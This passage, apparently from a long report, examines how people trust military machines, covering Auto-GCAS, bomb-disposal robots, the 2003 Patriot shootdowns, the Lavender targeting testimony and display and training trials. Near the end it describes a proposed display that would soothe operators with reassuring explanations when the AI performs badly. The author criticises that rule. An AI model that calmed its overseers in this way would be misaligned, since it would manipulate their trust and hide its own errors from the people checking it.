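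Blaming the hardware may be sound reasoning, because a broken sensor on one aircraft, like the cracked lens on one drone, is no reason to distrust the others. But a pilot has less reason to expect a rescue in the faulty aircraft, since recovery depends on hardware as well as software. Some of Kox's students overlooked this dependence when they blamed a robot's sensor and excused the robot. An interview can't establish whether the F-16 pilots made the same mistake, because that depends on whether they flew the affected aircraft more carefully.

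Pilots said that activations did no harm to reputation, which Ho and colleagues had not expected. Rescues also became public, although a pilot might well have kept quiet about one where some people think that good pilots don't crash. According to Air Force Reserve Command, one rescued pilot from an allied country, call sign Ocho, travelled with his instructor to Edwards Air Force Base to meet the people who had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot who died in 2001 when he flew into the ground in an aircraft without the system.

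A pilot who hears Ocho's story at such a meeting learns that the system works in real flight, but she may also feel relief or gratitude, or imagine herself in his seat. The interviews can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the emotion. In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Joseph Lyons, one of the Air Force researchers, said that pilots had disliked the idea at first but learned to appreciate that the system could save their lives and didn't interfere very often.

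After a save in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory put the total at 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* later raised it to 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In August 2026, *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Each count has one more pilot than aircraft because some aircraft carry two people. Both later figures imply far fewer saves per year since 2020 than before. That might reflect safer flying or less flying, but the published counts may simply be out of date.

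Twelve saves is a small sample for judging reliability. Even if the system had worked every time a pilot needed it, 12 successes in a row would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). Confidence in the 98 percent figure has to come from the engineering and the flight tests, though stories of saves may have persuaded more pilots than the tests did.

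The pilots reported that their early dislike of the system faded as they learned that it rarely interfered and sometimes saved lives. Since they can switch it off, the best behavioural evidence would be a record of how often they do so, and whether they do it more after a needless intervention.

### Robots that technicians name and mourn

Bomb-disposal robots are much simpler. A technician drives one by remote control, watching through its camera, and uses its arm to examine or disrupt a device from a safe distance. The robot makes few decisions, if any, so a technician's trust in it is more about its motors, radio link and gripper than its judgement.

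Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists for her University of Washington dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013). They told her clearly that the robot was a tool. Yet they named their robots, often after celebrities, wives or girlfriends, and some painted the name on the side. When a bomb destroyed a robot, they felt frustrated, angry or sad. Some said they were angry about losing important equipment, then called the robot a "poor little guy" or mentioned a funeral.

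Those feelings had several possible sources. A technician who loses a robot may have to walk up to the next bomb himself, which would make anyone angry. Some operators said they could tell who was driving a robot by the way it moved. Some thought of the robot as an extension of themselves, and to them a broken one might feel like a personal failure. Teams may have held robot funerals out of grief, as a joke or to relieve tension when they were frightened.

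The technicians said their feelings did not affect how they did their work. Carpenter was less sure, and worried that a technician who cared about a robot might hesitate to send it into danger. Interviews are a poor way to settle this. A technician may not notice that he waited an extra minute or chose a different approach, and if he is proud of his professionalism, he has a reason not to admit it. A technician who talks warmly about a robot might also send it to its destruction without hesitating.

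Records of what teams did would be better evidence, but a small effect would be hard to find. If technicians approached the bomb in person on 5 percent of callouts when their robot had no name and on 7 percent when it had one, a researcher would need about 2,200 callouts of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The researcher would also have to account for the possibility that teams name the robots they have used longest.

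A technician who protects a robot isn't necessarily attached to it. Suppose that approaching a bomb in person carries a 1 in 500 chance of death, and sending the robot carries a 1 in 10 chance of losing it. If a replacement arrives at once, going in person to protect the robot is hard to justify, because it treats losing the robot as one-fiftieth as bad as the technician's own death. But if a replacement takes a week, and the team would have to approach ten bombs on foot in that time, losing the robot adds 10 × 1/500, or 2 percent, to the chance that someone dies. Sending it today has a 1 in 10 chance of causing that loss, so it adds 1 in 500 to the chance of a death, the same as the risk of going in person. If the wait is any longer, even a technician with no feelings for the robot would go in person and save it for later bombs.

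### Battlefield stories and their sources

The most famous stories about attachment to military robots are less well supported than their frequent repetition suggests. "Bots on the Ground", a 2007 *Washington Post* article by Joel Garreau, describes a robot shaped like a stick insect that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost one leg after another until an army colonel, unable to bear watching it drag itself along, stopped the exercise and called it inhumane. Garreau heard the story from the robot's designer, Mark Tilden, so the account of the colonel's feelings is secondhand, and the event took place at a test range in Arizona rather than in combat.

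The same article describes a soldier who brought the remains of a robot called Scooby-Doo to a repair shop in Baghdad and wanted that robot back, not a new one. The source was the man who ran the shop, who had seen this himself. The soldier's reaction is good evidence of attachment, but it came after the robot was destroyed and doesn't show that he had ever held it back from a bomb.

Two other stories would be stronger evidence if researchers could confirm them. P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009) mentions a soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. If true, the anecdote shows someone risking his life for a machine, but it doesn't establish why. He may have needed the robot for the next bomb, or wanted to keep it from the enemy. The story that a robot called Boomer received a funeral with a 21-gun salute in Iraq may well be true, but it is weak evidence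 because it became widely known through an anonymous Reddit comment in 2013.

### Whether caring about a robot changes the risks people take

Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) studied this question experimentally in *Band of brothers and bolts*. Participants carried out a simulated mission with robots that could be damaged, and some teams worked with a robot that the researchers had given human-like traits. The researchers looked at what people did with the robots during the mission, which is better evidence of behaviour than a statement of sympathy afterwards.

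Mark Billinghurst, one of the researchers, says in Contact Air Land and Sea's *Study finds soldiers care about robots* that teams with a personified robot took significantly more care to limit the harm it suffered. He adds that participants who used robots little or not at all achieved about as much overall as those who used them, but had to work harder. Billinghurst calls this extra work "self-sacrifice".

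The finding about care is stronger than the finding about effort. If the only difference between the teams was how the researchers presented the robot, the robot's usefulness for later tasks can't explain why some teams protected it more. The finding about effort compares people who chose to use robots with people who chose not to, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, more skilled players might have needed the robots less and scored just as well without them.

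The Australia's Science Channel headline *Troops are putting themselves in harms way to protect robot mates* goes well beyond this. The danger was simulated, and the participants put in extra effort without risking their safety. A player can keep a charming robot intact while giving up very little. A technician might have to walk to the bomb to protect his robot, and the prospect of dying could easily outweigh his fondness for it.

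Even a weak effect could matter. If attachment led technicians to approach in person on one extra callout in 20, with a 1 in 500 risk of death each time, it would cause one additional death in every 10,000 callouts. Few teams would see such a death, so technicians could sincerely say that their feelings made no difference. Wen's result and Carpenter's interviews can therefore both be right.

Attachment can also help a team. University of Michigan's *Humans and robots* describes an experiment in which people and robots moved five water bottles from one point to another. Teams encouraged to identify with their robots, or with the team as a whole, became emotionally attached and performed better. Nothing threatened the robots in this task, so attachment could motivate people without making them hold a robot back. Affection may lead bomb-disposal technicians to maintain a robot well and drive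 it skilfully, which is what they do most of the time, but it may also make them a little slower to send the robot to its destruction when lives are at stake.

### Uncrewed wingmen and rescue robots

Users of future machines will have more reason to think about a machine's judgement as well as its reliability. Researchers asked 166 operational F-16 and F-22 pilots what would most hinder their trust in two such systems, one that would prevent collisions between aircraft and an autonomous wingman that would fly beside a crewed fighter and carry out the pilot's orders.

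Pilots mostly had the same concerns about the collision system as about Auto-GCAS, namely reliability and interference. They worried that directing the wingman would add to their work and that there would be no human decision maker in its cockpit. Some asked who would be accountable for what it did. They also saw an advantage in having a wingman that could take on the most dangerous targets. Bomb-disposal teams use robots for a similar reason, but the advantage depends on pilots being willing to lose the aircraft.

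After many of the interviews, an expert showed pilots a video of the collision system working during a close, high-speed pass. The researchers report that trust rose almost at once, though they didn't measure this formally. One successful video is weak evidence of reliability, so the pilots may have gone from trusting the system too little to trusting it too much. The researchers recommended showing failures as well.

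The US Air Force's first two prototypes of this kind of uncrewed aircraft flew in August and October 2025, and later that year companies announced that an F-22 pilot had directed a drone from his cockpit. These flights show that the radio links and controls can work, but they are not evidence about trust, because a company chooses the task, the crew and which flights to report. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes better evidence, the study in which pilots told reliable drones from unreliable ones, but those drones were simulated.

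*Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports that 13 pilots, most of them with military experience, also disagreed widely among themselves about cockpit technology that would help a disoriented pilot. Two who had flown light civilian aircraft suggested that pilots of those aircraft would welcome it more. One explained that in such an aircraft "I don't have two yellow handles to pull", referring to the handles of an ejection seat. If he is right, pilots' acceptance of the technology depends partly on whether they have another means of escape.

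Ukrainian units have used remotely driven ground robots to evacuate casualties from positions that drones make too dangerous for medics. In November 2025, a Ukrainian medical battalion announced that an armoured robot had rescued a soldier who had been stranded for 33 days, after several earlier attempts had failed. The announcement shows that such a rescue is possible. Like other accounts from units and manufacturers, it doesn't include how many rescues fail or how many soldiers refuse to be carried by a robot.

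A soldier who lies down in such a robot relies on it completely. He may trust it, or he may be terrified of it and see no other way to survive. Interviews with survivors could show which was true for them and what the journey meant to them. Researchers would also have to interview soldiers who had another choice, including those who waited for a medic, to find out whether fear keeps anyone from getting in.

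## Accident reports and testimony from operations

Interviewers can talk only to survivors. When someone dies because a crew relied on a machine or didn't, investigators reconstruct the decision from recordings, radar data and witness statements. The danger in these cases was real, whereas the evacuation experiments used artificial smoke. But investigators mostly look for faults in equipment and procedures, and seldom ask what anyone felt.

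### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar to track objects in the sky, a computer to classify them and a launcher to fire missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

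The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and, with about one minute to decide, fired.

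The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile partly because of how it was flying as it began its descent. Programmers had made the criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though they could have limited them to the threat known to exist in Iraq. The lack of a reply to the identification signal was another criterion, so if the crew took it as separate confirmation of the computer's classification, they counted the same evidence twice.

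A missing transponder reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the crew, and the Patriot battery had not loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the main identification system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

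The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft. It also thought the computer would probably have changed the label if they had waited, because the Tornado's path was changing. But a crew who believed the label would have expected to be hit while they waited.

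In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, John Hawley (2007) puts the time available at less than 10 seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. He may have started counting later than the British board did. The difference matters because a minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see.

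The crew that shot down the Tornado may well have been frightened, but the published accounts don't describe their feelings. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. A calm crew following the same rules would also have fired, so fear isn't needed to explain the decision.

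Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, reports that pilots feared flying where Patriots were operating because the radars so often locked on to them. Their fear was therefore well founded. This doesn't show that fear made this pilot fire, since the Defense Science Board says the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy one.

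### An order to get ready

The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, happened after commanders had become more cautious. They wanted a second look before any launch, so units kept their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode.

According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

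According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In that version, the officer accepted the computer's classification and acted on it, whereas in Hawley's version he had not yet decided to fire and was mistaken about what the system would do with his order. Even an officer who thoroughly distrusted the track could have made that mistake while waiting for more information.

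According to the summary, operators at two batteries and the command centre became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars close together could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft, so the second report may have had the same cause as the first. Suppose that after the first report there was an even chance of a real missile, and that the second battery was certain to report a real one. If the second battery independently reported a false missile once in 100 times, its agreement would raise the probability of a real one to 1/1.01, or 99 percent. If interference that fooled the first battery would also fool the second nine times in ten, the probability would rise only to 1/1.9, or 53 percent.

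### How the Army taught its crews to trust

The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Hawley describes the same culture in his 2007 report and adds that crews were to trust the system "without question". Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had not included this in crew training. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised that training as rote drills. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

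Hawley called the result automation bias, but he warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army taught them. He traced the trust to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles left the Army "very full of itself". His account attributes the feelings of pride and complacency to the institution. A new operator could follow the machine because her instructors told her to, without feeling any warmth towards it. Hawley's account is partly interpretation. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and been ignored, so he has both unusual knowledge of the case and a stake in it.

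The system's record shows why crews could easily misjudge it. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The units also fired on friendly aircraft twice, which was about once in 20,500 sorties but 18 percent of their 11 engagements. An operator could be right that the computer hardly ever mistook an aircraft for a missile, but wrong to assume that a track labelled as a missile almost certainly was one.

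The average also combines two functions with different results. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. In Lee and See's terms, the crews' trust lacked specificity, because they extended it from a task the machine did well to one it did badly.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage. Commanders had first trusted the system too much, then allowed it almost no role, even in the task it did well. No more missiles came, so nobody died as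 a result of the decision.

The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but telling them it could be wrong didn't give them the skill to recognise when it was. During a test of improved software a few years after the war, Hawley's team still saw crews shoot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often.

### The Black Hawk and its autopilot

On the night of 10 March 2015, a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter on a training mission hit the water off Florida less than five minutes after take-off, killing seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) uses the crash as one of two examples of deaths caused by distrust in automation. The published details of the investigation provide little evidence that distrust caused the crash.

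Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy* (2015) draws on the investigation file. About 15 seconds after the helicopter reached the water, the lead pilot said he was pulling back to the east, but he was turning north. The aircraft climbed, fell, went backwards and spun. He gave the controls to his co-pilot, who also became disoriented and suggested engaging the autopilot. The autopilot didn't work because the helicopter was by then "outside the required flight parameters". According to a note between the journalists that was left in the published article, this was 17 seconds before impact. The co-pilot's last words were "climb, climb", three seconds before impact.

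Brill and colleagues add that the crew had set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. In their slides, they ask why the crew were reluctant to use automation, but they offer no evidence of reluctance. Setting up the hover suggests that someone intended to use it. The co-pilot's suggestion also fits poorly with strong distrust, although a man who disliked the autopilot might still have tried it as a last resort.

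Disorientation alone could explain the delay. A pilot who believes he is flying east has no reason to hand over control until he discovers he isn't, and by then the aircraft may be moving in ways the autopilot can't handle. The crew may also have been unfamiliar with this model. The lead pilot had nearly 1,083 hours with night-vision goggles, but fewer than 82 of them in a UH-60M, and the co-pilot had 13.

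Late use of an autopilot is therefore only slight evidence of distrust. Suppose that 20 percent of crews distrust it. In conditions like these, suppose that 90 percent of distrustful crews would engage it too late, and so would 60 percent of the others because they are disoriented. After learning that a crew engaged it too late, we should put the probability of distrust at

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27$$

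which is not much higher than before. Records of how often these pilots had used the autopilot on earlier flights would tell us more.

The investigators did reach a conclusion about trust in a person, the lead pilot. Mission briefings had required a cloud ceiling of at least 1,000 feet and three miles of visibility. A witness said that, within an hour of take-off, someone had told the lead pilot of ceilings below 200 feet. Both crews went anyway. Investigators thought the crews had probably failed to challenge him because of their "high respect and over-confidence" in his judgement and flying. The second crew turned back less than three minutes before the crash.

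After the crash, a senior officer told investigators that he would have put his wife and children in the back of that aircraft. This sounds like the emotional trust McAllister described between colleagues, though it also reflected thousands of hours of competent flying. The investigators recommended refresher training on weather rules, disorientation and crew coordination. Marine Corps Times mentions no recommendation about trust in the autopilot, which the investigators would probably have made if they had thought distrust caused the crash.

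### Testimony about targeting in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, whose testimony the *Guardian* also reported. The officers said that the army had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage the program had marked as many as 37,000 people.

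One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the officers, they mainly checked that the person was male, and the army had approved this use of the program after a sample suggested that it was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate applied to all 37,000, the program would have marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. In the courtyard example, a 90 percent probability barely meets the threshold for firing, and that threshold does not account for anyone else in the building. Some officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant.

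An officer who had used Lavender said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. He said everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. "The machine did it coldly," he added. "And that made it easier."

He may have meant that he relied on Lavender because he thought it was more accurate than his grieving colleagues. Grief can make people vengeful, and a program without feelings can't mark a man out of anger. But people still chose Lavender's threshold, how carefully to check its output and how many civilian deaths were acceptable. If grief or anger influenced those choices, the program's lack of emotion offered little protection.

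His last sentence also suggests relief. Choosing a person to kill is painful, and confirming a name already on a list may be less so. An officer could then rely on the program for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. But "easier" might just mean faster. Officers also said commanders pressed them for more targets, and someone under that pressure would welcome a quick method however he felt about killing.

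The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law. Both sides describe software that helped people select targets, but they disagree about what it produced and whether the human check was more than a formality.

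The officers' names remain secret, so the public can't settle this by questioning them. Six people who chose to speak to journalists may not represent the many who didn't, and a person troubled by what he did has a motive to blame it on a machine. But some of the six described their own part in the killing, which they had little to gain by inventing. The military has an interest in denying the account. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would be better evidence than either side's statements, though they wouldn't show whether anyone felt relieved.

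### Relief from responsibility

The mechanism suggested by the officer's words has several steps. A person expects to feel guilty about a decision, thinks she will feel less guilty if a machine makes it, and so gives the machine's advice more weight than its accuracy justifies. A small model shows how far this could go. Suppose the drone operator regards either kind of mistake as a loss of 1. If she makes the mistake on her own judgement, guilt adds another 1, but if she made it by following the program, guilt adds only 0.2. She is wrong 28 percent of the time. She will prefer to follow a program with an error rate of *e* whenever

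$$1.2\,e < 2 \times 0.28, \quad\text{or}\quad e < 0.47$$

Without the guilt, she should follow it only if its error rate is below 28 percent. The prospect of relief would lead her to follow a program barely better than a coin toss.

Evidence from real deaths suggests that making a decision can feel worse than having someone else make it. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed American and French parents whose infants had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had made the decision themselves, felt worse afterwards than the French parents, whose doctors had usually made it. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the paper's experiments with hypothetical cases produced a similar difference. Participants disliked making the decision but also resented losing the right to make it, so wanting relief from the decision may not be enough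 to make people give up control.

Acting on instructions can also weaken the sense of agency, the feeling of causing the effects of one's actions. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), volunteers pressed a key that could give another volunteer a painful electric shock, and a tone followed each press. People usually perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they feel that they caused the effect. The volunteers judged the interval between press and tone to be longer when an experimenter ordered them to press a particular key than when they chose freely. Their brains also responded less strongly to the tone when they were following orders.

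An order from a person is different from a program's recommendation, which an operator can usually refuse. The experiment also shows how people respond to receiving an order, not that they seek orders out to feel better. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines reliance on machines more directly. Participants were paid more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could give a machine a general goal, such as maximising profit, and let it report for them. Delegating seems to have made people more comfortable with cheating, at least when they didn't have to tell the machine explicitly to cheat.

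Other evidence conflicts with this. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people objected to machines making life-and-death decisions in medicine, driving and war. Most of them were outside observers, though, who would not have to bear the decision themselves if the machine didn't make it. Holbrook's students are a closer comparison. They resisted the robot more when its advice pointed towards killing, whereas people looking for permission to kill should have resisted it less. But those students weren't grieving, and they could find relief by following the robot's advice to spare someone.

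No experiment here tests the whole sequence of steps. To do that, researchers would give all participants the same information about a machine's accuracy, but tell only some that its makers would answer for any mistake. If those participants deferred to the machine more often and felt less guilty afterwards, the wish for relief would explain their reliance much better than a belief about the machine.

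### Why investigators may find the wrong cause

Accident reports leave out the times a crew avoided an accident. No board would have investigated a Patriot crew that doubted a false classification and held its fire. Reading only about the shootdowns therefore makes trust look more dangerous than it was. Crews also acted on the computer's classification in the nine engagements of real missiles, when hesitation might have led to deaths.

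*Machine Failing* argues that boards of inquiry, often staffed by military operators, tend to avoid examining system design because they don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. Its example is the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built the ship's combat system.

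The *Vincennes* case also shows how hard it is to infer a mental state from a log. The system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Investigators blamed human error, including stress and a tendency to see what one expects. But the display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. An RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had fought unsuccessfully in the 1970s to have a rate-of-change indicator added.

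Another reconstruction, by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway, suggests that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing elsewhere. Operators who asked about the old number would have seen data for an aircraft that really was descending. The recordings therefore fit both a frightened crew who misread good data and a calm crew who read data about the wrong aircraft.

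Knowing the outcome makes a mistake look more obvious than it was. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge because he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias, and Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Evidence gathered before an accident is less prone to this bias. Government auditors published their criticisms of how the *Vincennes*'s combat system was tested three weeks after the airliner was shot down, but they had done their interviews months earlier. Hawley wrote his warning about Patriot 11 years before the shootdowns, and an officer on the investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything". Even such warnings should be treated with some caution, because people rarely count the ones that came to nothing.

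## Trials of interfaces, training and team roles

Patriot crews kept shooting down simulated friendly aircraft even after the Army taught them to question the computer. Remedies that sound sensible can fail, so displays, training courses and working arrangements need to be tested. Designers also disagree about how remedies should treat people's feelings. Some want to use feelings to strengthen teams of people and machines, while others want machines whose limits are plain and which give people no reason to grow fond of them.

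### Whether a machine should behave like a teammate

In 2015 the US Air Force announced plans for an estimated $7.5 million research contract on trust between people and autonomous machines. In the notice, quoted in Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, it asked how to "harness the socio-emotional elements" of trust in human teams and "inject them into human-robot teams". An Air Force spokesman said the goal was appropriate trust, not just more trust. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, objected to the notice's references to awareness and intent shared between people and machines, saying machines have neither. He thought military personnel already trusted machines too much, and he wanted research on how people can stay in deliberate control of weapons.

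The best argument for the Air Force's approach is that people will have feelings about machines whether or not designers plan for them. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two rovers in a test area of about 200 square metres. At one point the experimenters deliberately interrupted communications. One participant complained that the robot hadn't come to help and added, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." The rovers didn't look human, but this person still felt let down. Human teams have ways of preventing such feelings and recovering from them, and designers might adapt some for machines. Teammates also coordinate by tone, gaze and position when there is no time to explain. And in the moon exercise by Rivers and colleagues, people seemed to act on their trust in a robot only after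 a social conversation with it.

The best argument against it is that warmth tells the user nothing about whether the machine is right. Suppose the drone operator's program is right 90 percent of the time. It has a warning light that comes on in 60 percent of the cases where the program is wrong and 10 percent of those where it is right. When the light is on, the chance that the program is right is

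$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.60$$

and when the light is off, the chance is about 0.95. The operator now knows when to look again. A friendly voice that sounds the same in every case leaves the figure at 0.90, so if it makes her follow the program more often, it does so equally when the program is wrong.

This objection applies to constant warmth, not to all emotional expression. A voice that sounded worried exactly when the light comes on would carry the same information, and a frightened operator might notice it sooner. Attachment is harder to solve, because no expressive voice would solve it, however well calibrated. Wood points out that machines built for war should be expendable, and that soldiers who value a machine above their own safety defeat the purpose of having it.

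### Displays that direct attention

Trust may affect safety mainly through where people look. Suppose that during air combat an autopilot begins a dangerous manoeuvre that the pilot must correct within four seconds. Glancing at its display once every ten seconds gives her a 40 percent chance of looking in time. Glancing every five seconds raises the chance to 80 percent but leaves her less attention for the rest of the fight. She may look too often if she is uneasy about the autopilot, or too seldom if she feels comfortable with it.

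Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots strike this balance. Participants went through live air combat manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to be flying the aircraft, and they also had to do other combat-related tasks. The researchers tracked their gaze and head position and measured their workload, performance and trust. With the attention system on, task performance and trust rose, and workload fell.

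Testing in the air had an advantage over testing at a desk because the participants felt the forces of a real manoeuvre. But higher trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before. The system did not make the autopilot fly better, though pilots might reasonably have trusted the two together more if they expected the system to direct their attention to problems in time. A further experiment could test whether the added trust was justified by giving the autopilot occasional faults and counting how many the pilots catch with and without the system.

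Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, varied the accuracy of the machine's advice. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, they sorted five radar signals into real targets and decoys. The tablet showed the system's confidence that each signal came from a real target, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the readings from each aircraft and check the score for themselves. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

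Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout. It averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the advice was good or began well, and 2.37 in the two where it was bad or began badly. They also followed the advice more often in the higher-trust missions. So people can adjust both trust and reliance within minutes if they quickly learn whether the advice was right, which the drone operator in the courtyard may never do. Distrust from one mission didn't noticeably carry over to the next.

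The researchers concluded that the first few recommendations anchored trust for the rest of a mission. That may be true, but a person who merely tracked the share of correct advice would produce much the same averages. In one mission the first three recommendations were wrong and the last two right, so the running share was 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.40, an average of 0.13. In another, the first three were right and the last two wrong, which gives an average of 0.87. Someone who gave no special weight to first impressions would therefore report very different trust in the two missions. The paper's table of conditions contradicts its text by listing every recommendation in the second mission as wrong. The text fits the results better, since people would hardly have put so much trust in a system that was wrong every time.

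Scielzo and Lin hope that a display could eventually estimate a pilot's trust from bodily signals and change what it shows. Their heart-rate data offer little support for this. The difference between heart rate near a report on a decision and heart rate at other times was statistically significant, but it was only about 0.07 of a standard deviation. Someone using it to guess which of two readings was taken near a report would be right about 52 percent of the time. The simulator's metal shell also interfered with the sensors. The study compared good advice with bad advice and did not compare different displays. CAE USA, the training company that employs both researchers, paid for it.

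*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display of this kind for emergency teams. It would estimate stress, workload and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and adjust its explanations to match. An overloaded operator would get a short summary, and a stressed one would get a calming explanation early. The concept has not been tested in a trial, and one of its rules looks dangerous. When the AI performs badly, the display could respond with reassuring explanations to recover trust. But trust ought to fall if the AI really is performing badly, and an operator whose pulse has jumped because she spotted an error should not be calmed.

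### Explanations and the reluctance to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's advice, without adapting to the user's mood, reduced the aversion.

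This is very different from the officers' testimony about Lavender. An experiment has no grieving colleagues and no commanders demanding more targets, and either absence could explain the difference.

Rejecting advice more often when civilians are in danger can be sensible. The operator in the courtyard needed to be 90 percent sure before firing. If more bystanders make a wrong strike 19 times as bad as a missed enemy, she needs to be 95 percent sure. An officer who is 93 percent sure should then accept advice to fire in the first case and reject it in the second, whatever he feels about algorithms. Explanations that reduce this reluctance help only if they make him better at telling good advice from bad. Wood thinks explanations can help but may also give a false sense of security.

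### What the West Point comparison can prove

The most encouraging result on training comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets with members of the public aged 25 or under, using an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had run on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn had found that people who knew least about AI tended to be wary of it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to follow it too readily. This bias levelled off among people who knew a lot. If that pattern is causal, a thorough course on AI could reduce over-reliance, but a short introduction could increase it.

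Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes a study that compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public. The cadets were less than half as likely to accept mistaken advice from the AI. They scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were more likely to look at the tool's indication of its confidence. West Point had made people and machines a special academic theme for 2024–25.

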